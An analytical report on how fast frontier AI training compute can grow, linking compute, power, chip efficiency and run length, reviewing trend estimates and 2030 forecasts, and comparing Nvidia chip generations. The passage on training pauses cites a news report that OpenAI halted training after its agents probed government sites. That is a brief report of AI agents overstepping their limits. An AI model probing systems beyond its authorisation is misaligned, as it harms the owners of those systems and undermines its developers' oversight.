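# How fast frontier AI training compute can grow, and the efficiency gains each growth rate requires

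## Compute, power, efficiency and training time: how the quantities connect

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train one artificial intelligence (AI) model. For the largest models, it has grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2018. That growth requires chips, money and, above all, electricity. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, examined the obstacles to continued growth through 2030 and expected power to become the limiting factor before chip manufacturing. A company with a fixed supply of power can still train a bigger model if its hardware does more computation per unit of energy or if training runs longer. One equation relates compute, power, efficiency and training time.

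### What a training run computes

A large language model uses a long list of numbers, called parameters, to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. During training, the computer predicts each token in a batch of text, measures how wrong the predictions were, calculates how each parameter should change to reduce the error, and adjusts all the parameters slightly before moving to the next batch. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024).

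All of this is ordinary arithmetic on floating-point numbers, the format in which computers store decimals. One addition or multiplication of such numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A FLOP is a unit of work, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) is a speed, and the similar abbreviations cause a good deal of confusion. The usual estimate of a run's total, which *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies to more than a dozen models, is:

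training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The factor of six in the formula comes from about two operations per parameter to make each prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to calculate the corrections. For Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 3.8e25 in the field's usual shorthand, which matches the figure Meta reports. Epoch AI estimates that if every person on Earth did one calculation a second, training a frontier model would take about 400 million years.

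For a mixture-of-experts model, the formula should count only the parameters active for each token, because each token passes through only part of the network. Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion for each token, so training it on 17 trillion tokens took about 1.3e24 FLOP, a thirtieth of the figure its full parameter count would give. The formula leaves out the computation that relates the tokens in a passage to one another. In benchmarking notes for Llama 3.1 405B, Nvidia counts 2.17e16 FLOP for a sequence of 8,192 tokens, about 9% more than the formula gives.

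A single H100, the Nvidia chip that Meta used, would need about 1,200 years to train Llama 3.1 405B, even at its peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. The peak is twice as high with 8-bit numbers, so a peak speed means little without its number format. Because one chip is too slow, companies connect thousands of them in a cluster. Meta's cluster had eight H100s per server, two servers per rack, 192 racks per pod and eight pods in one building, or about 24,000 chips in all. The Llama run used up to 16,000 of them. The chips divide the model and the data among themselves, and they spend part of the time waiting for results from one another. They also work in step, so one failed chip can halt the whole job. Meta counted 466 interruptions during 54 days of the run.

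Since companies own chips of several generations, analysts add them up in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI counts 1.7 million of the older A100s as about 500,000 H100-equivalents. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that Epoch AI prepared for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), reports that the newer B200 performs 127% more FLOP/s than the H100, so each B200 counts as about 2.3 H100s.

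A frontier training run is one of the largest by compute at the time its model comes out. Epoch AI often sets the cut-off at the ten largest models, while the EPRI forecast of power demand starts from the top five. The set of frontier models changes quickly. Grok 3, which xAI released seven months after Llama 3.1 405B, used roughly ten times as much compute.

### Power and energy

Power is the rate at which a facility uses energy, so lengthening a training run lowers its power demand without changing its energy use. Suppose a run needs 24,000 megawatt-hours of energy. A 10-megawatt (MW) cluster can finish it in 100 days, and a 20 MW cluster of the same chips can finish it in 50. The two runs use the same energy, and at the same price per unit their electricity costs the same, but the second needs a grid connection twice as large.

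Comparisons with households often blur the difference between power and energy. Epoch AI compares the power demand of the Llama run to the average draw of 23,000 American households. For Grok 4, a later xAI model, it compares the energy used for training to what a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. Only the first comparison is relevant to whether a site has enough electrical capacity.

Power capacity has to cover peak consumption, which is higher than the average. EPRI cites an estimate that AI servers draw about 70% of their rated capacity on average. Meta found that tens of thousands of chips could raise or lower their consumption at once, for example when they all paused to save the model's state, causing swings of tens of megawatts.

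### The central equation

The first step is to count operations. A cluster's output is the number of chips, times the peak speed of each, times the share of that peak which the training achieves, times the length of the run:

compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × duration

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak computing speed that a training run achieves. EPRI puts it at 30–40% for most large runs. Meta reports 43% on 8,192 chips and 41% on 16,384, and attributes the drop to each group of chips processing a smaller part of each batch.

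The second step is to count watts:

power = chips × watts per chip, including overhead

Overhead more than doubles the power needed per chip. The H100 is rated at 700 watts (W). Epoch AI multiplies this by 1.96 to include the rest of the server and the network, and by 1.2 for cooling and losses in power distribution, then rounds the result to 1,700 W. EPRI uses about 1,500 W, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts xAI's Colossus cluster at 200,000 chips and about 300 MW, which is also 1,500 W per chip. Epoch AI's method for estimating the power of clusters uses a server multiplier of 1.82, and its work on frontier data centres uses a peak facility multiplier of 1.4; together they would give nearly 1,800 W. Any power figure calculated from a chip count is therefore uncertain by about a tenth.

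The number of chips appears in both equations, so it drops out when one substitutes the second into the first:

compute = power × (peak speed × utilisation ÷ watts per chip) × duration

The part in brackets is delivered efficiency, the useful operations that a facility gets from each joule of energy (a joule is one watt for one second). So:

**compute = power × delivered efficiency × duration**

Delivered efficiency is always lower than the figure on a chip's data sheet, which divides peak speed by the chip's rated power and ignores both idle capacity and the power used by everything else in the building. Better chips, better software and less wasteful cooling all raise delivered efficiency. The number of chips cancels out of the calculation, but it still matters because the chips have to be made and paid for, which is a separate limit from power.

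### A worked example: Llama 3.1 405B

Llama 3.1 405B is no longer close to the frontier, but it is still a good example because Meta disclosed enough to fill in nearly every term.

Epoch AI's calculation uses 16,000 H100s at 1,700 W each (27 MW in total) and a run of 72 days (6.2 million seconds). Running continuously at their 16-bit peak, the chips would have completed about 9.8e25 operations. The run needed 4e25 (Meta's 3.8e25, rounded), so utilisation was roughly 40%, in line with what Meta measured.

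27 MW over 72 days is about 47,000 megawatt-hours, or 1.7e14 joules. Dividing the run's 4e25 FLOP by that energy gives a delivered efficiency of 2.4e11 FLOP per joule. An H100's data sheet implies 1.4e12 FLOP per joule, six times as much. The run used about 40% of the chips' peak speed, and the chips accounted for about 41% of the facility's power capacity, so the two causes contribute almost equally to the gap.

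The duration is the weakest number here. Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, a catalogue page with Meta's own training figures, lists 30.84 million chip-hours for the 405B model. That is 80 days on 16,000 chips, whereas EPRI gives 90. The chip-hours are more reliable because they come from the developer and do not depend on how many chips were running on a given day. Using them and the unrounded 3.8e25 FLOP lowers average utilisation to about 35% and delivered efficiency to 2.0e11 FLOP per joule. Lost time may explain much of the difference, because Meta says only that useful training filled more than 90% of the elapsed time, and 72 days on 16,000 chips is about 90% of the chip-hours it lists. A range of 2.0e11 to 2.4e11 FLOP per joule is reasonable.

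These values also assume that the facility drew its full 27 MW throughout. If it drew 70% of that on average, the upper value would be about 3.4e11 FLOP per joule consumed. Rated capacity is still the more useful denominator for estimating how large a run a site could support. The choice of denominator doesn't affect growth rates as long as average draw stays the same share of capacity.

### From levels to growth rates

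If compute is the product of three terms in every year, then its growth factor is the product of their growth factors:

**compute growth = power growth × efficiency growth × duration growth**

A growth factor is the number by which a quantity multiplies in a year, so 40% growth is 1.4x. Any one term follows from the other three by division. Power growth, for instance, is compute growth divided by efficiency growth and by duration growth. EPRI works through a case with rates close to the historical ones, in which compute grows 4x a year, runs lengthen by 26% and hardware becomes 40% more efficient:

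4 ÷ 1.26 ÷ 1.4 = 2.27

Power demand must then grow 2.27x a year. Fourfold growth in compute is two doublings a year. Longer runs supply a third of a doubling, efficiency about half of one, and power the remaining 1.2, or about 60% of the total. EPRI and Epoch AI split compute growth into the same three factors, with somewhat different rates, to forecast that the largest single runs will draw 4–16 gigawatts in 2030.

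Small changes in an annual growth rate have large effects after a few years. At 2.27x a year, power demand grows 60-fold in five years. If efficiency improved by 26% a year instead of 40%, and nothing else changed, power would have to grow 2.52x a year, or about 100-fold over the same period.

Hardware gains come at irregular intervals, so they need converting to annual rates. A gain of G over n years is an annual factor of G to the power 1/n. EPRI calculates that the B200 delivers 62% more computation per watt than the H100, which came out about two years earlier; the square root of 1.62 is 1.27, or 27% a year. One-off gains convert in the same way. If a change of number format doubled efficiency once in five years, it would contribute a factor of 1.15 a year. Combined with a 33% annual trend in the chips, this makes about 1.5x a year for those five years, after which the extra factor disappears.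 A quantity that doubles every m months grows by a factor of 2 to the power 12/m each year. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, in an entry from September 2026, the record power capacity of a single data centre has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024, which is 2.3x a year.

The same arithmetic works for the computing speed of clusters, without the duration term. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* finds that the speed of the leading systems grew about 2.5x a year, as the number of chips and the speed per chip each grew 1.6x. Their power needs grew 2.0x a year, so computation per watt improved about 1.25x a year, close to the lower of the two efficiency rates above. These are peak speeds and don't account for utilisation.

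The equation is an accounting identity, so it holds whatever causes the growth. But EPRI acknowledges that changing one term may change the others. If runs stop getting longer, a developer might build clusters faster to keep compute on its old path, or might accept slower growth in compute. If a new chip halves the energy per operation, the developer might cut its power demand or train a model twice as large, and the second seems more likely where power limits the size of the run. EPRI defends holding compute growth fixed on the grounds that it has stayed fairly steady through many changes in the industry, and that larger runs also need more data and preliminary experiments, which take time to prepare however good the chips are. That argument is reasonable for the next few years, but it gets weaker the further the projection runs and the scarcer power becomes.

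When power is scarce, it makes more sense to fix the supply and solve for efficiency:

efficiency growth = compute growth ÷ (power growth × duration growth)

If a developer could double its power every year and kept its runs the same length, delivered efficiency would also have to double every year for compute to grow fourfold annually. The B200's gain over the H100, at 27% a year, is far short of that. The remaining step is to calculate how fast efficiency must improve, given realistic values for compute growth and power supply.

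## How fast frontier training compute has grown, and the rates projected to 2030

The usual estimate, that training compute grows fourfold to fivefold a year, comes almost entirely from Epoch AI. Epoch AI records the training compute of individual models in its database, *Data on AI Models*, which had more than 3,000 entries by September 2025. Many of these figures are estimates, because developers often don't disclose the details of their training runs. The estimates for some of the largest recent models are the least reliable.

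### Estimating undisclosed compute

If a developer publishes a model's parameter count and the amount of training data, the standard formula of six operations per parameter per token gives the training compute. According to *Estimation*, part of Epoch AI's documentation for the database, this is the preferred method because it needs no assumption about how well the chips performed. Epoch AI used it to estimate 2.5e25 FLOP for Doubao-pro, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance.

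For many models the hardware is easier to find out than the architecture, so Epoch AI works from chip-time, peak speed and utilisation instead. OpenAI wrote that the large version of ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, took roughly 2,500 chip-days on the V100, an older Nvidia chip with a 16-bit peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s. At 30% utilisation, the total is:

2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × 1.25e14 FLOP/s × 0.3 = 8.1e21 FLOP

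Guessing the utilisation adds little error here, since large runs usually fall between 30% and 50%. An unknown number format can add more. MedBERT's developers trained their medical model for a week on one V100 but did not say which format they used, and that alone could change the compute estimate by a factor of four.

When neither a model's architecture nor its training hardware is public, Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores. It fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute to models with known compute, then reads off the compute that would normally produce the undisclosed model's scores. This method overestimates compute when a developer has better algorithms or data, so Epoch AI tries to limit the error by fitting the curve to models of similar algorithmic efficiency. Sometimes the best evidence is the cost of training. Comments from Anthropic suggest that Claude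 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, from which Epoch AI infers a range of 1.1e25 to 1.0e26 FLOP.

Each entry in the database has a confidence label that stands for a 90% interval. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 either way, "likely" a factor of 10, and "speculative" a factor of 31. The label describes the least certain of three values (compute, parameters and data), so the compute estimate may well be more accurate than the label implies. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is labeled speculative, which implies a range of 6e23 to 6e26 FLOP. Its estimate of 2e25 FLOP rests on second-hand reports of the hardware and the length of the run. The estimate for Grok 4, xAI's July 2025 model, is 5e26 FLOP, and Epoch AI warns that it depends on xAI's often vague public statements.

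Errors of this size affect a trend line less than they affect a single estimate. Random errors largely average out over dozens of models, and an error that inflated every estimate by the same factor would raise the whole line without changing its slope. An error that grows or shrinks over time would change the slope, and this is a real possibility because developers of the newest frontier models disclose so little.

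Reinforcement learning also makes "training compute" harder to define. The model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This is part of post-training, which follows pre-training on large amounts of text. Epoch AI's database records pre-training in the main total and puts fine-tuning, meaning further training of a finished base model, in a separate column. In Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), however, "training compute" means all the computation in the final training run, including reinforcement learning.

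This hardly mattered while pre-training used about 100 times as much compute as post-training, which was normal until late 2024. Since then, by one estimate that Epoch AI cites, developers have been able to scale up post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, it grows from 1% of pre-training compute to the same amount in eight months. A model's total compute also becomes harder to define, because a large model may generate training data for a smaller one. Epoch AI leaves open whether the smaller model's total should include the compute used to generate that data.

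Epoch AI counts an operation on 8-bit numbers the same as one on 16-bit numbers, so switching to the less demanding 8-bit format shows up as growth in compute.

### Fitting the growth line

On a logarithmic scale, steady exponential growth is a straight line. Epoch AI therefore plots the logarithm of each model's compute against its publication date and finds the line that fits best:

log₁₀(compute) = a + b × date in years

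The annual growth factor is 10 to the power b. To estimate the uncertainty, the researchers draw 1,000 random samples from their list of models, refit the line to each, and report the range that contains most of the results. This range shows how much the slope depends on which models are in the list. It doesn't account for an error common to all recent estimates or for the choice of period and sample, and that choice matters a good deal.

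Epoch AI made all the fits below. "Notable" models are those with many citations, a record benchmark score, historical importance or wide use. "Top 10" models are those that were among the ten largest by compute when they came out.

| Sample | Period | Growth a year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1x | 3.7–4.6x |
| Top 10, single trend | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x | 4.9–5.7x |
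| Top 10, without AlphaGo | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2x | 3.6–4.9x |
| Top 10, with AlphaGo | 2018 to May 2024 | 3.3x | 2.8–4.1x |
| All notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5x | 7.4–12.2x |
| Top 10 language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0x | 3.1–7.3x |
| Top 5 language models | since 2020 | 5x | 4–6x |

The result for the top five language models is the current headline figure and was still on Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard in its update of 5 November 2026. Its interval comes from a separate Epoch AI summary. The other rows come from a 2024 analysis in which Epoch AI recommended "4–5x a year" as a summary of the whole set. With more recent data, the trend for notable models since 2010 has risen slightly, to 4.4x a year.

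The estimated growth rate depends on the start date because growth at the frontier slowed around 2018. A single line fitted to the top-10 models since 2010 gives growth of 5.3x per year, but a line that bends in 2018 fits much better and gives 4.2x per year after the bend. Epoch AI thinks it plausible, but isn't confident, that early experiments grew quickly because they were small compared with the hardware already on hand and researchers could simply use more of it, while training runs beyond about 1e22 FLOP needed large dedicated clusters.

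Language models followed the same pattern a little later. They started with far less training compute than the largest systems of other kinds and caught up around 2020 with GPT-3. Since then, the training compute of the largest language models has grown about 5x a year. The 9.5x in the table is higher because it is an average over 2017 to 2024, which includes the years of catching up, so it would be a mistake to project it forward.

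Including AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing systems, lowers the estimated post-2018 growth rate from 4.2x to 3.3x. Both used enormous amounts of compute for their time, most of it to simulate games, so including them makes growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards. Epoch AI excludes them as untypical of modern AI. That was reasonable in 2024, but it is harder to justify now that language models also spend a rising share of their training compute on reinforcement learning.

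The growth estimate also depends on the shape of the fitted trend. If the trend can jump in 2018 as well as change slope, estimated growth afterwards is 4.8x a year (3.8 to 6.0), again without the AlphaGo systems. This version fits the data about as well as the one that only changes slope. Roughly the same set of models can therefore support estimates from 3.3x to 4.8x a year, or from a 390-fold to a 2,500-fold increase over five years.

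By contrast, the cut-off for "frontier" has little effect on the estimated growth rate. In a later analysis of models since 2018, Epoch AI found that frontier training compute grew 4.2x a year, with an 80% interval of 3.7x to 4.6x. It got similar results for the top five, ten and fifteen models and for start dates from 2017 to 2019.

Individual record-holders provide a rough check. GPT-3 used about 3e23 FLOP in May 2020. Growth of 4x a year from there predicts 1e25 by March 2023, and 5x predicts 3e25; the estimate for GPT-4 is 2e25. From GPT-4 to Grok 4, compute rose by a factor of 25 in 28 months:

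25^(12/28) ≈ 4.0x a year

From GPT-3 to Grok 4, a little over five years, training compute grew 4.3x a year. These figures agree with the fits, but a growth rate calculated from only two models is sensitive to errors in either estimate. If GPT-4's true compute were three times the estimate, growth from GPT-4 to Grok 4 would be only 2.5x a year, and if it were a third of the estimate, 6.4x. An error of the same size would change the GPT-3 to Grok 4 rate less, because that comparison covers more years.

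### Thin evidence since 2025

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, very likely used less training compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI gives this ranking but no FLOP figure for either model. Each earlier generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that continuing that pattern would have taken about 1e27 FLOP of pre-training.

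Its explanation is that new reasoning techniques in late 2024 made extra post-training so productive that a developer could cut pre-training roughly tenfold and still get the same performance. OpenAI could therefore beat GPT-4.5 with a smaller model. Applying the same techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have required more experiments and more post-training data, and competition left little time for either. GPT-5 doesn't mean that OpenAI had less hardware, since its total spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

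The change extended beyond OpenAI. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best-performing models used less than three times its compute, which is growth of at most 1.6x a year. Over the same period, the compute used to train the largest models grew about 5x a year. The two rates can both be right because the largest models were often not the best. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used much more compute than GPT-4 but did not clearly outperform its rivals. A growth rate of 4x or 5x a year therefore describes the largest training runs and is a poor guide to how much compute a leading product needed.

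Epoch AI expected the slowdown to be temporary. Once post-training is as large as pre-training, a developer can no longer get further gains by tripling it without greatly increasing the total budget. Epoch AI therefore thought GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and a reliable estimate of its training compute would be the best available test of the forecast.

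Such estimates are scarce. Epoch AI still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run in a summary that links to survey data from July 2026. The summary may be out of date, since it also lists an older site as the largest data centre. If nobody had trained anything larger by November 2026, growth since GPT-4 would have been 2.4x a year. More likely, someone has trained a larger model without disclosing it. Either way, the 5x figure on the November dashboard is much weaker evidence about growth in 2026 than the dashboard's date suggests.

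Available hardware limits how much training compute a developer could have used. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has a capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. Running all of it for 90 days at 40% utilisation would produce about 4.6e27 FLOP, nine times the Grok 4 figure. Growth of 5x a year from Grok 4 requires about 4.3e27 FLOP by November 2026. Staying on the trend was therefore physically possible, but a developer limited to one site would have had to devote nearly all of Colossus 2 to a single run for three months.

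### Why clusters grew more slowly than training runs

Clusters are easier to observe than training runs, because owners announce them and they need buildings and power lines. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, is the main study of them. The researchers collected data on about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025 and fitted trends to the 57 that were among the world's ten fastest when they began operating. They estimate that the data cover only 10–20% of existing capacity, so one missing system could affect the trends.

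The 16-bit peak speed of leading AI clusters grew 2.5x a year (90% interval 2.4 to 2.7), with 1.6x from more chips and 1.6x from faster ones. Chips in general improved more slowly, at about 1.4x a year, but owners of leading clusters buy the best ones. Hardware costs grew 1.9x a year and power needs 2.0x (1.6 to 2.2). The power figure is rounded, as it is also reported as a doubling every 13 months, which is 1.9x a year. The direct fit for computation per watt, 1.34x a year, is therefore slightly higher than the 1.25x that the rounded rates imply.

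In January 2019 the leading system was Summit, a US government machine for scientific research that had about 28,000 chips, needed 13 MW of power and cost about $200 million. By March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, which had 200,000 chips, needed 300 MW and used an estimated $7 billion of hardware. Colossus was 57 times as fast as Summit, which works out to growth of 1.9x a year over six years. The fitted rate is higher because Summit was unusually large for its time, and few systems came near it until 2021.

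Training compute grew 4.2x a year while cluster performance grew 2.5x, but most of the gap disappears in a like-for-like comparison. Companies carried out nearly all the large training runs, and the performance of their leading clusters grew 2.7x a year, compared with 1.9x for public ones. Developers also moved from 32-bit to 16-bit and partly to 8-bit numbers, and rating each company cluster at its best available speed raises the growth rate to 3.0x. Longer training runs contributed another 1.4x a year, which brings the total to 4.2x (3.0 × 1.4).

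Epoch AI found a similar split in an independent breakdown based on the training runs themselves, attributing 1.69x a year to more chips, 1.41x to faster chips and 1.53x to longer training. These multiply to 3.6x, short of the measured 4.2x, because developers disclose different details for different models. Utilisation may account for some of the gap. It seems to have improved about 1.1x a year, but only 22 models have data on it. In both breakdowns, longer runs supply a quarter to a third of the growth, which is a problem for any projection that assumes the trend will continue.

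Developers might also have made their runs larger by using more of each cluster. Pilz and colleagues find that the largest company clusters were about ten times as fast as the largest runs required, and that this ratio held throughout the period. The margin may have narrowed since, because Grok 4's estimated 5e26 FLOP would have occupied all of Colossus for about 73 days at 40% utilisation. A developer that already gives a run its whole cluster can only make the run larger by building a bigger cluster, training for longer or connecting several sites. Google reportedly trained Gemini 1.0 across several clusters, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-4.5.

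If the trends since 2019 continue, the leading cluster in June 2030 will have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts (GW) of power. Pilz and colleagues think the chips and money are attainable but expect power to be the main constraint. Even that cluster would not keep training compute growing at its past rate of 4x a year. A 90-day run at 40% utilisation would use about 6e28 FLOP, roughly a seventh of the 4.5e29 FLOP that 4x annual growth from Grok 4 would reach by then.

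### Rates projected to 2030

Published projections of growth in the coming years range from 1.25x to 5x a year. Much of this spread arises because forecasters are projecting different quantities. Compute for the largest training run can grow faster than its developer's total compute if the developer devotes a rising share of its chips to that run. A leading company's compute can grow faster than the world's stock of chips if the company's share of that stock rises.

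| Source and date | What grows | Rate a year | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI dashboard, November 2026 | Largest language-model runs | 5x | Since 2020, "set to continue through 2030" |
| Epoch AI model counts, May 2025 | Largest single run, median scenario | 4.6x | To 2030 |
| Dean, April 2025 | Compute available to the leading AI company | 3.4x | To December 2027 |
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, April 2025 | Speed of the leading cluster | 2.5x | To June 2030 |
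| Dean, April 2025 | World stock of AI compute | 2.25x | To December 2027 |
| Europe 2031, 2026 | World stock, in gigawatts | 2.2x, falling to 1.25x | 2026 to 2031 |
| Dean, April 2025 | World output of AI chips | About 1.25x | After 2027 |

The 4.6x comes from Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), a study of how many models would be covered by regulations based on compute. In its median scenario, spending on the largest cluster continues to grow at its historical rate of about 3x a year and reaches $200 billion by 2030. Better price-performance and longer runs account for the remaining 1.5x.

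These numbers are hard to reconcile with the cost of real clusters. Colossus already represented about $7 billion of hardware in March 2025, and spending would have to grow only about 2x a year from there to reach $200 billion in 2030. For compute to grow 4.6x a year, price-performance and longer runs would then have to contribute 2.3x a year, far more than they have in the past. If spending instead grew 3x a year from Colossus, the 2030 cluster would cost well over $1 trillion, more than in Epoch AI's aggressive scenario. The 4.6x figure is best read as a continuation of the trend, since nobody has yet shown an affordable way to achieve it.

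In Epoch AI's conservative scenario, spending levels off at $30 billion per cluster after disappointing results. Compute for the largest run would then grow only as fast as price-performance and training time allow, or about 1.5x a year at historical rates. Even in the median scenario, spending growth drops to 20% a year after 2030 because of limits on power and chip manufacturing.

In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario of rapid AI progress, Romeo Dean (2025) uses a model of chip supply to project compute across the industry. He expects the world's stock of AI compute to grow 2.25x a year until the end of 2027, and the leading company's share of it to grow 1.5x a year, to 15–20%. At those rates, the leading company's compute would grow 3.4x a year. Not all of that growth goes to training, since Dean expects companies to use a larger share of their compute for experiments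 and for generating data. He projects that the leading company's training runs will use over 20 times as much compute in 2027 as in 2024, or at least 2.7x more each year.

A company can only temporarily grow its compute faster than the world's stock by raising its share. If it held 20% of the world's compute at the end of 2027 and kept raising its share by 1.5x a year, it would own all of it before the end of 2031. In practice its share would have to stop rising much sooner, and its compute could then grow only as fast as the world's stock. Josh You made this argument in a May 2026 Epoch AI newsletter, and he thinks the top companies could reach that point within a few years. They could then keep up their earlier growth only if total chip production accelerated.

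Forecasters who model the supply chain expect growth to slow. Dean expects growth in chip output to fall from 1.65x a year to about 1.25x after 2027, when silicon wafer production starts to limit the supply of AI chips. *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to Europe 2031's 2026 scenario about Europe's position in AI, projects that growth in the world's compute stock will slow from 3.4x a year historically to about 2.2x in 2026 and 1.25x by 2031. *Compute Forecast* says this is in line with forthcoming work by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, so it isn't fully independent of Dean's forecast.

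Europe 2031's growth rates seem to describe power, before any gains in chip efficiency. The paper measures compute in gigawatts, and its rates are consistent with its projected rise from 30 GW at the start of 2026 to 370 GW by 2031. Dean's 1.25x a year counts chips of a fixed size, so it also leaves out efficiency gains. If chips improved by another 1.35x a year, the historical rate Dean uses, computing capacity would grow about 1.7x a year. That is still less than half the historical growth rate of the largest runs.

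Build times could slow growth earlier. Epoch AI's index of its publications, *Our latest work*, lists a September 2025 newsletter by Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho titled *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. The index also lists a January 2026 finding that global AI computing capacity was doubling every seven months, or growing 3.3x a year, so the expected slowdown in the growth of the world's stock had at most just begun by then.

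The high and low projections conflict less than they seem to, because the high ones extend the record of individual runs, while the low ones describe worldwide supply, mostly towards the end of the decade. Training compute might grow 4x a year until the end of 2027 and 2x a year after that, which would average 2.8x a year from mid-2025 to mid-2030. None of the supply forecasts gives a growth rate for a single run in 2030, but they make 4x or 5x a year hard to defend for the whole period unless the largest runs use a growing share of the world's chips.

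Developers may also train less than their hardware allows. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of the reinforcement learning for its latest models, and it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The next month it paused training of its latest models again and said it would resume only when it was confident of having additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). Pauses of a few weeks barely affect the trend. If compute grows 4x a year, a two-week delay leaves it about 5% lower than it would have been. A six-month halt across the industry would halve it and reduce average growth over five years from 4x to about 3.5x a year. The loss need not be permanent, because data centre construction can continue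 during a pause and the next run can start on a larger cluster.

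## How much more computation per watt each chip generation delivers

Published estimates of how fast AI chips gain peak speed per watt of rated power range from 26% to 55% a year. Over five years the lower rate multiplies efficiency by 3 and the higher by 9, so the amount of compute a fixed power supply can support in 2030 depends heavily on which rate holds. Much of the disagreement comes from a single change in 2017, when Nvidia added specialised matrix hardware to its chips. From 2017 to 2024, the peak speed per watt of its main training chips in 16-bit arithmetic rose by about 27% a year.

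### Where the gains come from

At the H100's data-sheet efficiency of 1.4e12 FLOP per joule, each operation uses about 0.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and arithmetic accounts for only a small part of that. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that the arithmetic for one 16-bit operation uses about 0.15 picojoules. Moving data takes far more energy. Sending one bit across a chip takes 0.6 picojoules and reading one bit from external memory takes about 5, so fetching a single 16-bit number uses as much energy as the arithmetic for about 500 operations. A chip can only be efficient if it uses each number many times before fetching another.

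Smaller transistors raise speed per watt because switching them takes less charge. The energy a transistor dissipates falls roughly with the square of its dimensions, so halving its length and width cuts that energy to about a quarter. The wires between transistors haven't improved in the same way, because the energy needed to charge a wire depends on its capacitance, and capacitance per centimetre has hardly changed since 2007. Ho and colleagues think wires now probably use more of a chip's energy than transistors do, so shrinking the transistors saves less than it once did.

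Lowering the voltage saves energy in both transistors and wires, because the energy needed to charge either is proportional to its capacitance times the square of the voltage. Going from today's 0.7 volts to 0.6 would save 27%. For decades manufacturers lowered the voltage each time they made transistors smaller, but they have little room left to lower it further. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis that puts the practical minimum at about 0.5 volts, with 0.2 needed to limit the current that leaks through idle transistors and another 0.3 to drive enough current when they switch.

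Specialised matrix units raise speed per watt by reducing the instructions and data fetches needed for each calculation. An ordinary core on a graphics processing unit (GPU) does one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia's first matrix units could multiply two four-by-four grids of numbers and add a third in one cycle, which takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions. One instruction controls all of these operations, and the unit fetches each number in the two multiplied grids once and uses it in four multiplications. Later versions work on larger grids, but the initial switch from single operations to grids cannot be repeated.

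Since 2016 Nvidia has placed stacks of high-bandwidth memory close to the logic in its leading data-centre chips, which saves energy on each bit because data travels a shorter distance. It also keeps the arithmetic units supplied with data, which raises the speed a chip achieves in practice but not the peak on its data sheet. In the leading chips, memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip can read data) still grew only 30% a year from 2007 to 2025, while 16-bit speed grew 69% a year.

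Larger packages make each chip faster but do not by themselves increase speed per watt. Manufacturing equipment limits the size of a single piece of silicon, or die, and the H100's die, at 814 square millimetres, is already close to that limit. Nvidia therefore puts two dies in each B200 and sells them as one chip. Two dies do twice the work at twice the power, so the energy per operation stays the same. Dean expected Rubin, Nvidia's 2026 chip, to be six times as fast as the H100 but to contain 2.4 times as much silicon. That leaves a 2.5x gain in speed per unit of area, rather than per watt, over three years, or about 1.35x a year.

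Extra silicon can still save energy indirectly, because more of it can produce the same output at a lower voltage and clock speed. But Ho and colleagues calculate that an H100 sold for about $30,000 in 2023 and would use only about $3,000 of electricity in five years of continuous running. Buyers therefore have little reason to pay for more silicon just to save energy if they have plenty of power, but much more reason if their grid connection is fixed.

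### From the P100 to Rubin

The table compares Nvidia's main data-centre chips using 16-bit numbers. It excludes the optional speed-up that newer chips offer when half the numbers in the data are zeros. Speeds and rated powers are Nvidia's figures, except for Rubin's power and the B300's 16-bit speed, which is half its 8-bit speed.

| Chip | Release or first shipments | 16-bit peak, FLOP/s | Rated power | FLOP/s per watt | Gain over the previous chip |
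|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 2.1e13 | 300 W | 7.1e10 | – |
| V100 | 2017 | 1.25e14 | 300 W | 4.2e11 | 5.9x in about a year |
| A100 | 2020 | 3.1e14 | 400 W | 7.8e11 | 23% a year |
| H100 | Late 2022 | 9.9e14 | 700 W | 1.4e12 | 28% a year |
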